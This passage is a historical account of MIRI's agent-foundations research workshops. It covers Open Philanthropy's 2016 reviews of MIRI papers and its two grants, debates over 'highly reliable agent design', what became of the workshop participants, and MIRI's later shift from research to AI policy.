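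Two internal reviewers read each of the four papers. They came from a group of four advisers: Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and the machine learning researcher Christopher Olah. Steinhardt and Amodei had already argued with MIRI about its strategy in 2013, so they were well informed but not new to the question. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. MIRI wanted logical induction kept confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's programme on AI risk, reviewed it, after a presentation. Dewey spent about 100 more hours trying to understand the research agenda.

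### What the reviewers thought of the mathematics

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains the reviews of the three finished papers. The HOL paper impressed its outside reviewer, who knew of no general-purpose theorem prover that had previously supported reasoning about a program that checks proofs about programs that check proofs, and so on to any chosen depth. The reviewer estimated that about twenty people in the world could have started such a project immediately. But Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried the method on an actual self-updating program, and apparently had not built the working proof checker inside HOL that such a program would need.

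Neither of the two outside reviewers was excited by "Inductive Coherence". Its criterion requires probabilities to converge along certain sequences of sentences in which each implies the next, and one reviewer saw no reason to care about such sequences. That reviewer also noted that the algorithm's running time grows double-exponentially, and suspected that no program could tell how close an estimate was to its final value. The other reviewer wanted natural examples in which the method gave sensible probabilities and earlier methods did not.

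Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, agreed that the lack of examples was a weakness and gave one. A reasoner should be able to start without the axioms of Peano arithmetic and come to accept them. Demski's prior can't do this, because it treats the infinitely many induction axioms as independent and so gives probability 0 to all of them being true together. Soares considered the algorithm progress even though it was very slow, because he was comparing it with theories that no program can carry out at all.

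The paper on delays got the worst reviews. It describes a forecaster who combines several experts' predictions and may learn the outcomes only much later, for example because each outcome is the result of a long computation. One outside reviewer found gaps in the proof of the main theorem and could not confirm that the proof was valid, but expected that it could be repaired with considerable effort. The other thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. Soares admitted that the proof was "a bit lax", and Taylor posted clarifications of the disputed steps.

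The first reviewer also asked why the paper did not use the standard method, which gives more weight to experts with better records. Soares replied with a good counterexample. One fair coin settles the next 10 outcomes, another the next 100, another the next 1,000, and so on, and the forecaster learns each batch of outcomes only when it ends. One expert always predicts heads, one always predicts tails, and one always gives the correct probability, 50 per cent. After a batch of 1,000 heads, the expert who always predicts heads has by far the best record. The standard method therefore gives this expert the most weight in the next batch, even though heads is no more likely than tails.

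Before the reviews, Soares had predicted what the outside reviewers would think. The table gives his probabilities, in per cent.

| Paper | Bad | Middling | Good | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection in HOL | 25 | 65 | 10 | Very favourable |
| "Optimal Predictors" | 40 | 35 | 25 | Very mixed, counting internal reviews |
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20 | 60 | 20 | Unenthusiastic |
| Delays | 35 | 57 | 8 | Unfavourable |

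He also said he would be "quite surprised" if anyone found serious technical flaws. He did not find "Inductive Coherence" or the paper on delays very compelling on its own. They were valuable to MIRI because the simplest ways of achieving the papers' two goals were incompatible, and trying to reconcile them had led to logical induction.

Overall, Open Philanthropy considered the work nontrivial but unimpressive, apart from the HOL paper. It compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years, and its advisers thought a supervised student would achieve substantially more.

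Yudkowsky had argued before the reviews that difficulty was the wrong measure. He expected the methods that eventually work in a safe AI to have simple cores that would seem obvious to a reviewer, and he saw MIRI's more difficult proofs as a sign that it was still confused about the subject. He may well be right about good ideas, but plenty of useless ideas are also simple, and an outsider can't use his argument to tell the two apart.

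### Usefulness and the first grant

The internal reviewers also assessed whether the papers would help make AI safe. One reviewer of the HOL paper expected future AI systems to rely on rules of thumb and use logic only when it was helpful, so problems about proofs would hardly affect them. This reviewer thought there were easier solutions even for an AI that did rely on proofs, such as giving the first agent enough axioms of trust for a long but finite line of successors. The paper's other internal reviewer was also sceptical, but rated the paper about as promising as most AI safety research.

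Soares replied that rules of thumb probably won't work well if they approximate a method that doesn't work. MIRI had no plans to build agents that reason in arithmetic. It studied their failures because they revealed a gap in the theory of reasoning, and a finite supply of trust would hide that gap without explaining it. This answers the proposal of a finite line, but it assumes that the gap matters for other kinds of systems, which the reviewers doubted.

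The internal reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" objected that the paper dealt with the power of a reasoner more than its safety. A system that misses a pattern can be safe if it knows how uncertain it is, but an inductively coherent system can be certain of something false for a long time, provided it eventually corrects itself. The reviewer preferred research like double Q-learning, which corrects a common machine learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate how well its actions will turn out. Soares agreed that this work was valuable, but thought that machine learning researchers would do it without MIRI.

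Open Philanthropy's advisers generally did not think solving the problems MIRI worked on was crucial. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. MIRI's case did not depend on a different forecast of how AI would arise by default. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one speaker had already said that the easiest route to general AI was probably a "massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". Soares thought the real disagreements were about how hard it would be to make such a system safe without understanding its reasoning, and whether basic research could change which kind of AI came first.

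Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget, rather than $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It made the grant partly because it doubted its own verdict, since Christiano, who had thought about these questions longer than the other advisers, was the most optimistic about MIRI. Open Philanthropy also credited MIRI with describing the problem of giving AI the right values in depth as early as 2001, and expected the grant to increase the number and variety of people working on AI safety. It gave less weight to MIRI's new machine learning agenda and the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review.

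### Dewey's doubts in 2017

Dewey (2017), in *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work*, explained his doubts about this research (HRAD), which covered logical uncertainty, decision theory and trust in successors. He summarized the case for HRAD as an argument that advanced AI will have a huge impact, and that people may be unable to intervene once it is powerful enough. According to this argument, without a satisfying account of how an AI should reason, its designers will make many mistakes, and even small ones could be catastrophic.

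Dewey agreed with much of this but doubted that HRAD would supply the account. The closest precedents were Solomonoff's theory of induction and AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses Solomonoff's method to choose its actions. Dewey knew of no case where such a theory had helped someone predict or fix a fault in a real AI system. He gave a mature version of HRAD about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping to build safe AI if researchers did little other safety work, and 10 per cent after allowing for other work.

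Dewey favoured an alternative that came largely from Christiano. It would train an AI to reason in steps that people demonstrate or approve, and to check with them when a situation is unfamiliar. The AI could then reach a disastrous decision only through a chain of steps that people had endorsed. Dewey thought this approach suited AI research at the time, although hardly anyone had worked out whether it could succeed for a system much more capable than people.

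He also took it as evidence against HRAD that few AI researchers supported it. He knew of a counterexample, since he thought MIRI's decision theory was good philosophy even though few philosophers had taken it up. In that case he trusted a few philosophers who had examined it closely, but the people he trusted most on HRAD, Open Philanthropy's advisers, were mostly unconvinced.

Soares replied that he did not expect small mistakes to cause a catastrophe directly, but that an early one could make an AI very hard to align with what its makers want. He compared such mistakes to an early decision about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which was still causing security problems decades later. He thought AIXI had had little influence partly because it combined ideas researchers were already using, and he preferred to compare HRAD with probability theory, which helps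 people design and analyse machine learning systems. Another commenter suggested temporal logic as a comparison. Programmers use it to state requirements such as "a process that asks for a resource eventually gets it", and it helps them even though it describes only part of a program.

One reader suspected that Christiano's approach looked better only because fewer people had criticised it. Christiano replied that it was also more concrete, which gave critics more to criticise, and that MIRI would eventually face many of the same problems. For example, a logical inductor can be unreliable in ways that resemble the failures of machine learning. The reader also noticed that all four of the 2016 advisers had a background in machine learning or favoured approaches based on it, and might share a blind spot. Someone answered that Christiano had started with MIRI's approach and moved away from it,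 which weakens the suspicion about him but not about the other three.

### The second grant

Later in 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, which was two and a half times as much per year as the first grant and would cover about half of MIRI's budget. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and whom others in machine learning considered outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with these qualifications who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's mathematics. It also worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement, because it had by then made several other grants in the field.

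Most of its advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of MIRI's research. The favourable review made it more confident only that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. One favourable review is weak evidence that the research is useful, but it counts against the earlier impression that the mathematics was unimpressive.

Neither grant depended on a judgement of the workshops, but the critics' remarks suggest that MIRI lacked people who knew the neighbouring fields. In the 2013 exchange, Fallenstein admitted that participants in the July workshop should have known Gaifman's work on logical uncertainty better. Muehlhauser reported that MIRI had tried to pay the philosopher Rachael Briggs $20,000 to write up its decision theory for philosophers, but the job proved too laborious. Three years later, Open Philanthropy was still concerned about MIRI's limited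 contact with academia. Workshops could have helped, but a week with the right specialist would not replace the continuous supervision the advisers had in mind.

### Later judgements

The dispute over HRAD's usefulness continued after the grants. Rice (2020), in *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*, found it unclear what the two sides disagreed about. In one version of the case for HRAD, clearer concepts help engineers notice and fix faults, even without an exact theory. In another, researchers find a precise mathematical theory and build an AI from it. Dewey's objection that nobody had applied such theories to real systems is much stronger against the second version. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, still described HRAD as one of the most controversial approaches to AI safety.

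In August 2026 Richard Ngo published a retrospective on the field, *What just happened?*. Open Philanthropy had criticised MIRI for being too far from machine learning, but Ngo wrote that people in the field had given up clarity about general AI to conform to the concepts of machine learning. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power?* quotes the passage.

A reader of Ngo's retrospective thought intelligence was probably too complicated for theories as simple as those of physics, and asked why Ngo thought so highly of the results on Löbian cooperation and the definability of truth. The reply was that motion and life also looked too complicated before Newton and Darwin. Another commenter added that only a few people had seriously tried to find such a theory of intelligence. These replies are a reason to keep looking for one, but they don't show that the workshops' results were a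 step towards it.

One doubter, apparently Slepnev, had contributed to the research and mentioned that the paper on Löbian cooperation cites him for its main result. He saw little connection between agent foundations and making current AI systems safe, and called agent foundations "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy". Another commenter recalled Yudkowsky saying in an interview that he "did his crying" in 2015, and took this to mean that Yudkowsky had stopped expecting anyone to solve the problem before superintelligence arrived.

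## 2012 to 2026: who came, who returned and what they did next

MIRI's workshops attracted young people with mathematical training more than established mathematicians. Thirty-five people attended the first seven numbered workshops, nine of whom had doctorates in mathematics. MIRI later hired six of the 35 as researchers, and others took prominent jobs in AI safety elsewhere. Several academics who contributed in 2013, including Sawin and Baez, never attended another workshop on MIRI's list.

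### Counting the participants

The counts below use the names in MIRI's list of workshops and count each person once, however many workshops they attended. They omit people who attended only the first day of a workshop, and the four colloquium workshops of 2016, for which MIRI names institutions but not people. "New" means new to the numbered series.

| Numbered workshop | Participants | New | Returning |
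|---|---|---|---|
| 1. November 2012 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2. April 2013 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 3. July 2013 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 4. September 2013 | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| 5. November 2013 | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| 6. December 2013 | 13 | 6 | 7 |
| 7. May 2014 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 8. August 2016 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 9. November 2016 | 13 | 3 | 10 |

Thirty-five people attended the first seven workshops, filling 68 places. Fifteen of them came more than once and filled 48 of those places. Yudkowsky attended the most workshops, followed by Christiano and Fallenstein with five each, and Bárász and Herreshoff with four each. The two workshops in 2016 added six people, bringing the total to 41. Twenty of the 41 attended at least two numbered workshops.

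Some people returned for a different kind of meeting. Of the 20 who attended only one of the first seven workshops, nine appear again later on MIRI's list, including Leike and Kumar. So 24 of the original 35 attended at least two MIRI workshops of some kind.

Of the 35 newcomers at the introductory workshops of 2015, nine came to a later workshop on the list, but only Eisenstat and Garrabrant came to a numbered one. Altogether, 74 different people attended a numbered or introductory workshop.

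People who first attended in 2015 returned much less often than those who first attended in 2012 and 2013. This doesn't show that they were less interested, because they had fewer later meetings to attend and MIRI chose whom to invite.

### How many were mathematicians

MIRI's list gives people's institutions but not their departments, so it doesn't show how many came from mathematics, logic or philosophy. MIRI's review of 2013 has better evidence in its description of that year's participants. They are the same 35 people as on the list, since everyone at the workshops of November 2012 and May 2014 also attended one in 2013.

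Fifteen of the 35 participants had a doctorate: nine in mathematics, four in computer science, one in cognitive science and one jointly in philosophy and computer science. These figures understate the participants' mathematical training because they leave out people who were still studying for a doctorate.

Only three of the 35 were assistant professors or more senior. At their first workshop, 25 listed a university affiliation, five worked at Google and three were independent. The other two were Yudkowsky and Bas Steunebrink of IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory.

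MIRI published no similar figures on degrees for 2015. Of that year's 35 newcomers, 22 came from a university or college and seven from companies, including Twitter and Ericsson. The introductory workshops reached more people, but the group was not noticeably more academic.

### The people MIRI hired

Finding people to hire was one of MIRI's three aims for the workshops, and the one it most clearly achieved. By the end of 2013 MIRI expected to hire two of that year's participants. In March 2014 Muehlhauser announced two new Friendly AI researchers, almost certainly Soares and Fallenstein. The table shows the participants who later joined MIRI's research staff. The last column gives the first workshop at which MIRI listed them as staff, which can be many months after they started.

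| Researcher | First workshop | Affiliation then | Listed as MIRI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein | April 2013 | Bristol | May 2015 |
| LaVictoire | April 2013 | Wisconsin | May 2015 |
| Critch | April 2013 | UC Berkeley | August 2016 |
| Taylor | April 2013 | Stanford | August 2016 |
| Demski | July 2013 | University of Southern California | November 2017 |
| Soares | December 2013 | Google | May 2015 |
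| Garrabrant | May 2015 | UCLA | August 2016 |
| Eisenstat | May 2015 | Twitter | November 2017 |
| Benson-Tilsen | August 2016 | UC Berkeley | November 2017 |

MIRI later hired four of the eight people who first came to its three-week workshop in April 2013, but only two of the 23 who first came to the other workshops of 2013, and two of the 35 newcomers of 2015. Three weeks of joint work may be a better test of a colleague than three days, and MIRI reported learning "a great deal" about the April participants. But MIRI had picked that group itself, before it opened applications, and probably started with the people it already thought most promising.

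Some of the hires did not stay long. By November 2017 Critch was back at UC Berkeley and Taylor was independent. Garrabrant and Demski stayed until 2024. According to Haydar, Eisenstat still gave MIRI as his affiliation when he spoke at Carnegie Mellon in April 2025. A copy of MIRI's staff page on Longterm Wiki, apparently from spring 2026, lists Eisenstat and Fallenstein under research.

### Academics who kept to their own subjects

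Sawin proved the main theorem of the July 2013 workshop and worked on another result in December. Hahn wrote the December note on scientific induction. Neither appears on MIRI's list after that month, and neither does Ackerman, who attended in December, or Kenny Easwaran of the University of Southern California, who attended the September workshop on decision theory. A workshop could thus get useful work from a visiting academic in a week without leading to a longer commitment.

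Baez was the best-known mathematician to attend. Soon after the December workshop, Muehlhauser interviewed him for MIRI about how he does research (*John Baez on Research Tactics*). He does not discuss the workshop, but his answers help explain why someone like him might come once and not return. He looks for problems in the gaps between disciplines and tries to talk to many people, both reasons to attend an unusual workshop. He also keeps long lists of questions, thinks about them on and off for years, and works hard on one only when he thinks it is important and sees how to solve it. When he was younger, he tried problems he had no idea how to solve, and usually failed.

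MIRI's problems were mostly of the kind that Baez had learned to avoid. Nobody knew how to solve them, and a week was too short to develop what Richard Feynman called an "inside track", a private insight that gives a researcher a head start. But what workshop participants did closely resembled another of Baez's tactics, which is to try easier and easier versions of a problem that is too hard until he reaches one he can solve. Modal agents and the procrastination paradox are simplified problems in this sense.

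Baez had already moved from quantum gravity and higher category theory to more applied subjects in 2010 because he was concerned about climate change. So he was willing to choose problems for their importance, but he had chosen a different problem from MIRI's. In *Interview on Physics Forums* (2016), Baez still described himself as a mathematics professor at the University of California, Riverside, where he had taught since 1989.

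Other academics worked on subjects close to MIRI's without joining it. Campbell-Moore attended the Oxford workshop in November 2013 and kept publishing about self-referential probability. Hannes Leitgeb, one of her later co-authors, had attended the first day of a 2013 workshop. Freer attended two workshops in 2013 and two of the machine learning workshops in 2016. Haydar reports that Freer gave two talks at Carnegie Mellon in 2025 on joint work with Ackerman. One was about how well a learner can approximate certain probability measures over mathematical structures, and the other was about what programs can compute about random processes. Ben Levinstein, who had come to an introductory workshop from Oxford, co-wrote another of the Carnegie Mellon talks, arguing that causal claims reduce to claims about probability.

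These careers fit the first part of a lesson MIRI drew from 2013. MIRI found earlier academic work related to every open problem Yudkowsky had described, and concluded that researchers could study many of the problems as ordinary mathematics, philosophy or computer science. The second part was Muehlhauser's view that people who weren't thinking about Friendly AI could work all day on something very close to MIRI's subject and produce nothing MIRI could use. The people who had contributed the most new ideas had the AI problem in mind.

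This weakens one of MIRI's original reasons for choosing mathematics, that a mathematician need not share its worries about AI. That was true of Sawin's theorem, which anyone can check and use. But choosing the next theorem to prove depended on what the theorem was for, and a mathematician who didn't care about that purpose had little reason to return.

### AI safety work outside MIRI

Several participants became prominent in AI safety at other organisations. Christiano was at OpenAI by November 2017. MIRI (2024) reported in its June newsletter that he had become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute that year. Leike had come to the Oxford workshop from the University of Freiburg. He later led OpenAI's "superalignment" team with Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The team worked on controlling AI systems more capable than all of humanity. According to Fortune (2024),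 Leike resigned in May 2024 and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Victoria Krakovna of Harvard attended an introductory workshop in 2015 and the first machine learning workshop in 2016. By March 2026 she was a research scientist at Google DeepMind and on the programme committee for the *London Alignment Workshop* (2026), where researchers discussed risks from advanced AI.

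People could attend a workshop and still disagree with MIRI. Steinhardt and Dewey, two of the sceptics who helped Open Philanthropy assess MIRI's research in 2016, had been at the April 2013 workshop, as had Christiano, who was more favourable. The workshops gave MIRI some of its best-informed critics. Without the workshops, Open Philanthropy would have had more trouble finding people able to judge the research.

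Dewey's case also shows how hard it is to say who was an outsider. By the time he attended, he was at Oxford and had published a paper on how an AI could learn values, which MIRI counted among its own earlier research. He would very probably have worked on AI risk even if he had not attended a workshop.

### Would they have done it anyway?

At least seven of the 35 participants, not counting Yudkowsky, had a clear earlier connection to MIRI or its ideas. Dewey was one of them. Armstrong, Dai and Drescher had attended MIRI's decision theory workshop in 2010, and Slepnev had contributed to the mailing list that followed. Herreshoff had worked with Yudkowsky before 2010, and LaVictoire had written his posts about decision theories in 2012.

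The true number is probably higher. Even the dozen or so applicants with little or no previous contact with MIRI had found the application form and wanted to spend a week on its research problems. Nobody seems to have recorded how many participants already belonged to the rationalist community around Less Wrong or to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources.

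Some of the people who first attended a workshop in 2015 already had ties to MIRI. Nick Hay of UC Berkeley, who came to an introductory workshop that year, had spent the summer of 2006 working with Yudkowsky and another researcher. MIRI invited applicants and MIRIx participants in 2015, so most of the newcomers had already shown an interest.

MIRI could roughly compare applicants who attended a workshop with those who didn't, because only 23 of the 60 promising applicants of 2013 attended one that year. If a much larger share of the 23 than of the other 37 later worked on AI safety, that would be some evidence that attending mattered. The comparison would still be biased in the workshops' favour, because MIRI presumably invited the best applicants first, and the keenest ones were more likely to make the trip. MIRI doesn't appear to have published what became of either group.

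Without such a comparison, the best evidence is individual careers, and it is mixed. Garrabrant and Christiano both had their own ideas about probability and logic before they attended a workshop, so they did not need one to become interested in the subject.

Soares's case is better evidence that MIRI changed someone's career. MIRI thought he could not have attended a workshop without first studying textbooks from its recommended list. He joined MIRI a few months after the December 2013 workshop and later led the organization. But the reading list came before the workshop and may have mattered as much. Someone willing to teach himself that much mathematics for MIRI's sake might also have applied for a job there directly.

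Michael Dennis and Critch, who co-wrote the 2022 paper on open-source game theory with Russell, had both attended MIRI workshops, Critch in April 2013 and Dennis in March 2017. They would probably have met anyway, since all three co-authors were at UC Berkeley.

The workshops probably influenced where people worked, and with whom, more than whether they cared about AI. They let MIRI see how someone did research before offering them a job, and gave people in Bristol, Wisconsin and Los Angeles a reason to consider moving to Berkeley. The collaboration between Garrabrant and Taylor on logical induction shows that this influence mattered.

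### The last meetings, in 2017 and 2018

MIRI held no tenth numbered workshop. It continued with shorter meetings, each lasting a weekend, for several different groups:

- On 25–26 March 2017, 11 people attended a workshop on agent foundations, aimed at people with technical backgrounds who had not worked much with MIRI before.
- On 1–2 April 2017, 17 people attended the fourth machine learning workshop, 14 of them from outside MIRI. The *Artificial Intelligence Journal* paid part of the cost.
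- On 18–19 November 2017, ten people discussed how MIRI's research related to Christiano's. Six of them, including Christiano, Dai and Taylor, had attended the workshops of 2013.
- On 20–22 July 2018, 13 people, most of them research interns, discussed the conceptual foundations of AI safety.

The July 2018 meeting is the latest on MIRI's list. Seven participants came from MIRI and five from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at UC Berkeley (CHAI, 2018). One of MIRI's interns, Evan Hubinger, was writing a paper with Garrabrant and three others on what MIRI called subsystem alignment, the problem of parts of an AI system working towards different goals from the whole.

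By then MIRI was putting more effort into another kind of workshop. Its *2018 in Review* (2019) describes eight workshops that year called AI Risk for Computer Scientists. The programmers and computer scientists who attended, with all expenses paid by MIRI, learned about AI risk and the work of several safety groups, and received some training in reasoning from the Center for Applied Rationality. The workshops were meant to help them decide whether and how to contribute, and find out whether they might want to join MIRI or a similar group.

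These workshops worked fairly well as recruitment. One 2018 participant joined MIRI full time, four became interns, and MIRI thought about ten more had good prospects of joining within a year. Several others had joined other safety organisations. But participants did not try to prove theorems at these workshops. The early workshops had combined research with recruitment, and MIRI now mostly did the two separately.

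MIRI's events continued to include mathematics. The 2018 summer fellows programme was more mathematical than the previous year's. It received over 170 applications for 30 places, compared with 50 for 20 places in 2017, so demand for this kind of event was growing when the research workshops stopped. Participants finished the programme by writing up new analyses, much as participants had in December 2013.

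### From mathematicians to engineers

MIRI wanted different people because its research had changed. In 2017 it started projects that relied much more on programming, and in November 2018 it explained them in general terms. Soares (2018) wrote in *2018 Update* that MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only with "a (relatively atypical) breed of mathematician". The new projects involved building software to test ideas about how an AI could reason transparently, and good engineers from many backgrounds could help.

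MIRI had chosen mathematics in 2013 partly because it seemed easy to hand over to other people. Five years later, Soares said that very few people had been suitable, and that MIRI had needed its hires to share its taste in research very closely. If he was right, more workshops would not have solved the problem, because MIRI needed people with that taste rather than more mathematicians in general.

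MIRI also stopped publishing most new results by default, and Soares said it would not release the technical details of the new work any time soon. Some of the older work stayed private for a while too. Soares said he had found a solution to the original version of the tiling problem and promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually", explaining that he no longer spent much time on papers.

Work on agent foundations continued alongside the new projects. In 2018 Garrabrant and Demski's *Embedded Agency* presented the problems from the workshops as parts of one larger question about how to describe good reasoning by an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. That year's published results fell short of Garrabrant's predictions in three of five areas. In decision theory, for example, he had predicted "modest" progress and rated the published work "weak-to-modest". MIRI warned that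 these ratings did not measure its overall progress, because it had kept more of its research private than Garrabrant had expected.

Secrecy made the old kind of workshop harder to run, because outside mathematicians could not contribute much to research that MIRI would not describe, and could not cite it or build on it afterwards. MIRI hired three researchers in 2018, including Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer. None of the three is among the named participants in MIRI's research workshops.

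### MIRI turns to policy

MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and moved towards public communication and governance in 2023. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) explained that alignment research, its own and other people's, had gone far too slowly to prevent a disaster. It now thought that human extinction was extremely likely unless governments agreed to suspend development of the most advanced AI, and it wanted to persuade policymakers and the public of this.

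The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. Soares and Yudkowsky had sponsored it, but as AI advanced they became more pessimistic that such research could produce significant results in time. MIRI considered giving the team a different focus or letting it operate independently under MIRI's legal and financial umbrella, but decided against both. Money does not seem to have been the main reason, since MIRI expected to end the year with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years.

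One reader of the announcement asked why an organisation that wanted to pause AI development would give up research that could make use of the pause. A MIRI employee answered that MIRI still supported some alignment research and was glad this kind existed, but that its leaders were not hopeful enough about it to keep funding it. Another reader had drafted an open letter against the decision but changed their mind after talking to the team. They concluded that the researchers would be better off raising their own money and setting their own agendas than working for an organisation that no longer believed in the research.

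Demski, who had first attended a workshop in July 2013, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024) that discussions about the team's future had taken up much of his research time that year. He planned to continue working on tiling agents and asked readers for monthly donations. People inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue with roughly the same research.

Demski also said that the years of secrecy had left him with a "somewhat burned-out feeling", and that he found it hard to see how secret work would ever do any good. There had always been an idea that something would happen if the researchers found a good enough result, but he never knew what. He thought secrecy slowed the research considerably by removing the feedback that public work gets, though some people at MIRI disagreed. He had just lost his job there, which may have affected his account, but the earlier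 history supports his point about feedback, since readers had found errors in the 2013 drafts within days or weeks.

Some of the research continued at other organisations. Alex Appel attended the March 2017 workshop as a student at the University of Nevada, Reno, and worked for MIRI the following year as a contractor and intern. In 2024 he joined ALTER-US, a project for mathematical research on AI safety. Its Israeli sister organisation, ALTER (2024), mentioned the hire in connection with MIRI's move away from such research.

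### Where the researchers meet now

Researchers in agent foundations now meet at conferences that MIRI does not organise. The first ILIAD conference took place in Berkeley in August and September 2024, two months after the MIRI team left. It covered several mathematical approaches to AI alignment, and its organisers expected more than 100 people. The confirmed speakers included Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy, who had attended an introductory workshop in 2015.

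A smaller series on agent foundations is closer in size and subject to the old workshops. *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU* invited applications for a five-day meeting at Carnegie Mellon in March 2025, with 30 to 40 places. The third meeting in the series followed in March 2026. Iliad's *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* gave a planned size of about 35 people and listed decision theory and logical induction among the topics. One such meeting has room for about as many people as attended MIRI's first seven numbered workshops combined.

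These meetings last about a week, as the MIRI workshops did, and ILIAD has kept the practice of helping with travel costs, for those who need it. They differ in who sets the agenda. Participants at MIRI workshops worked on MIRI's problems, usually with Yudkowsky present. ILIAD planned its third conference, in Berkeley in August 2026, for 150 to 200 people, who could propose and lead their own sessions.
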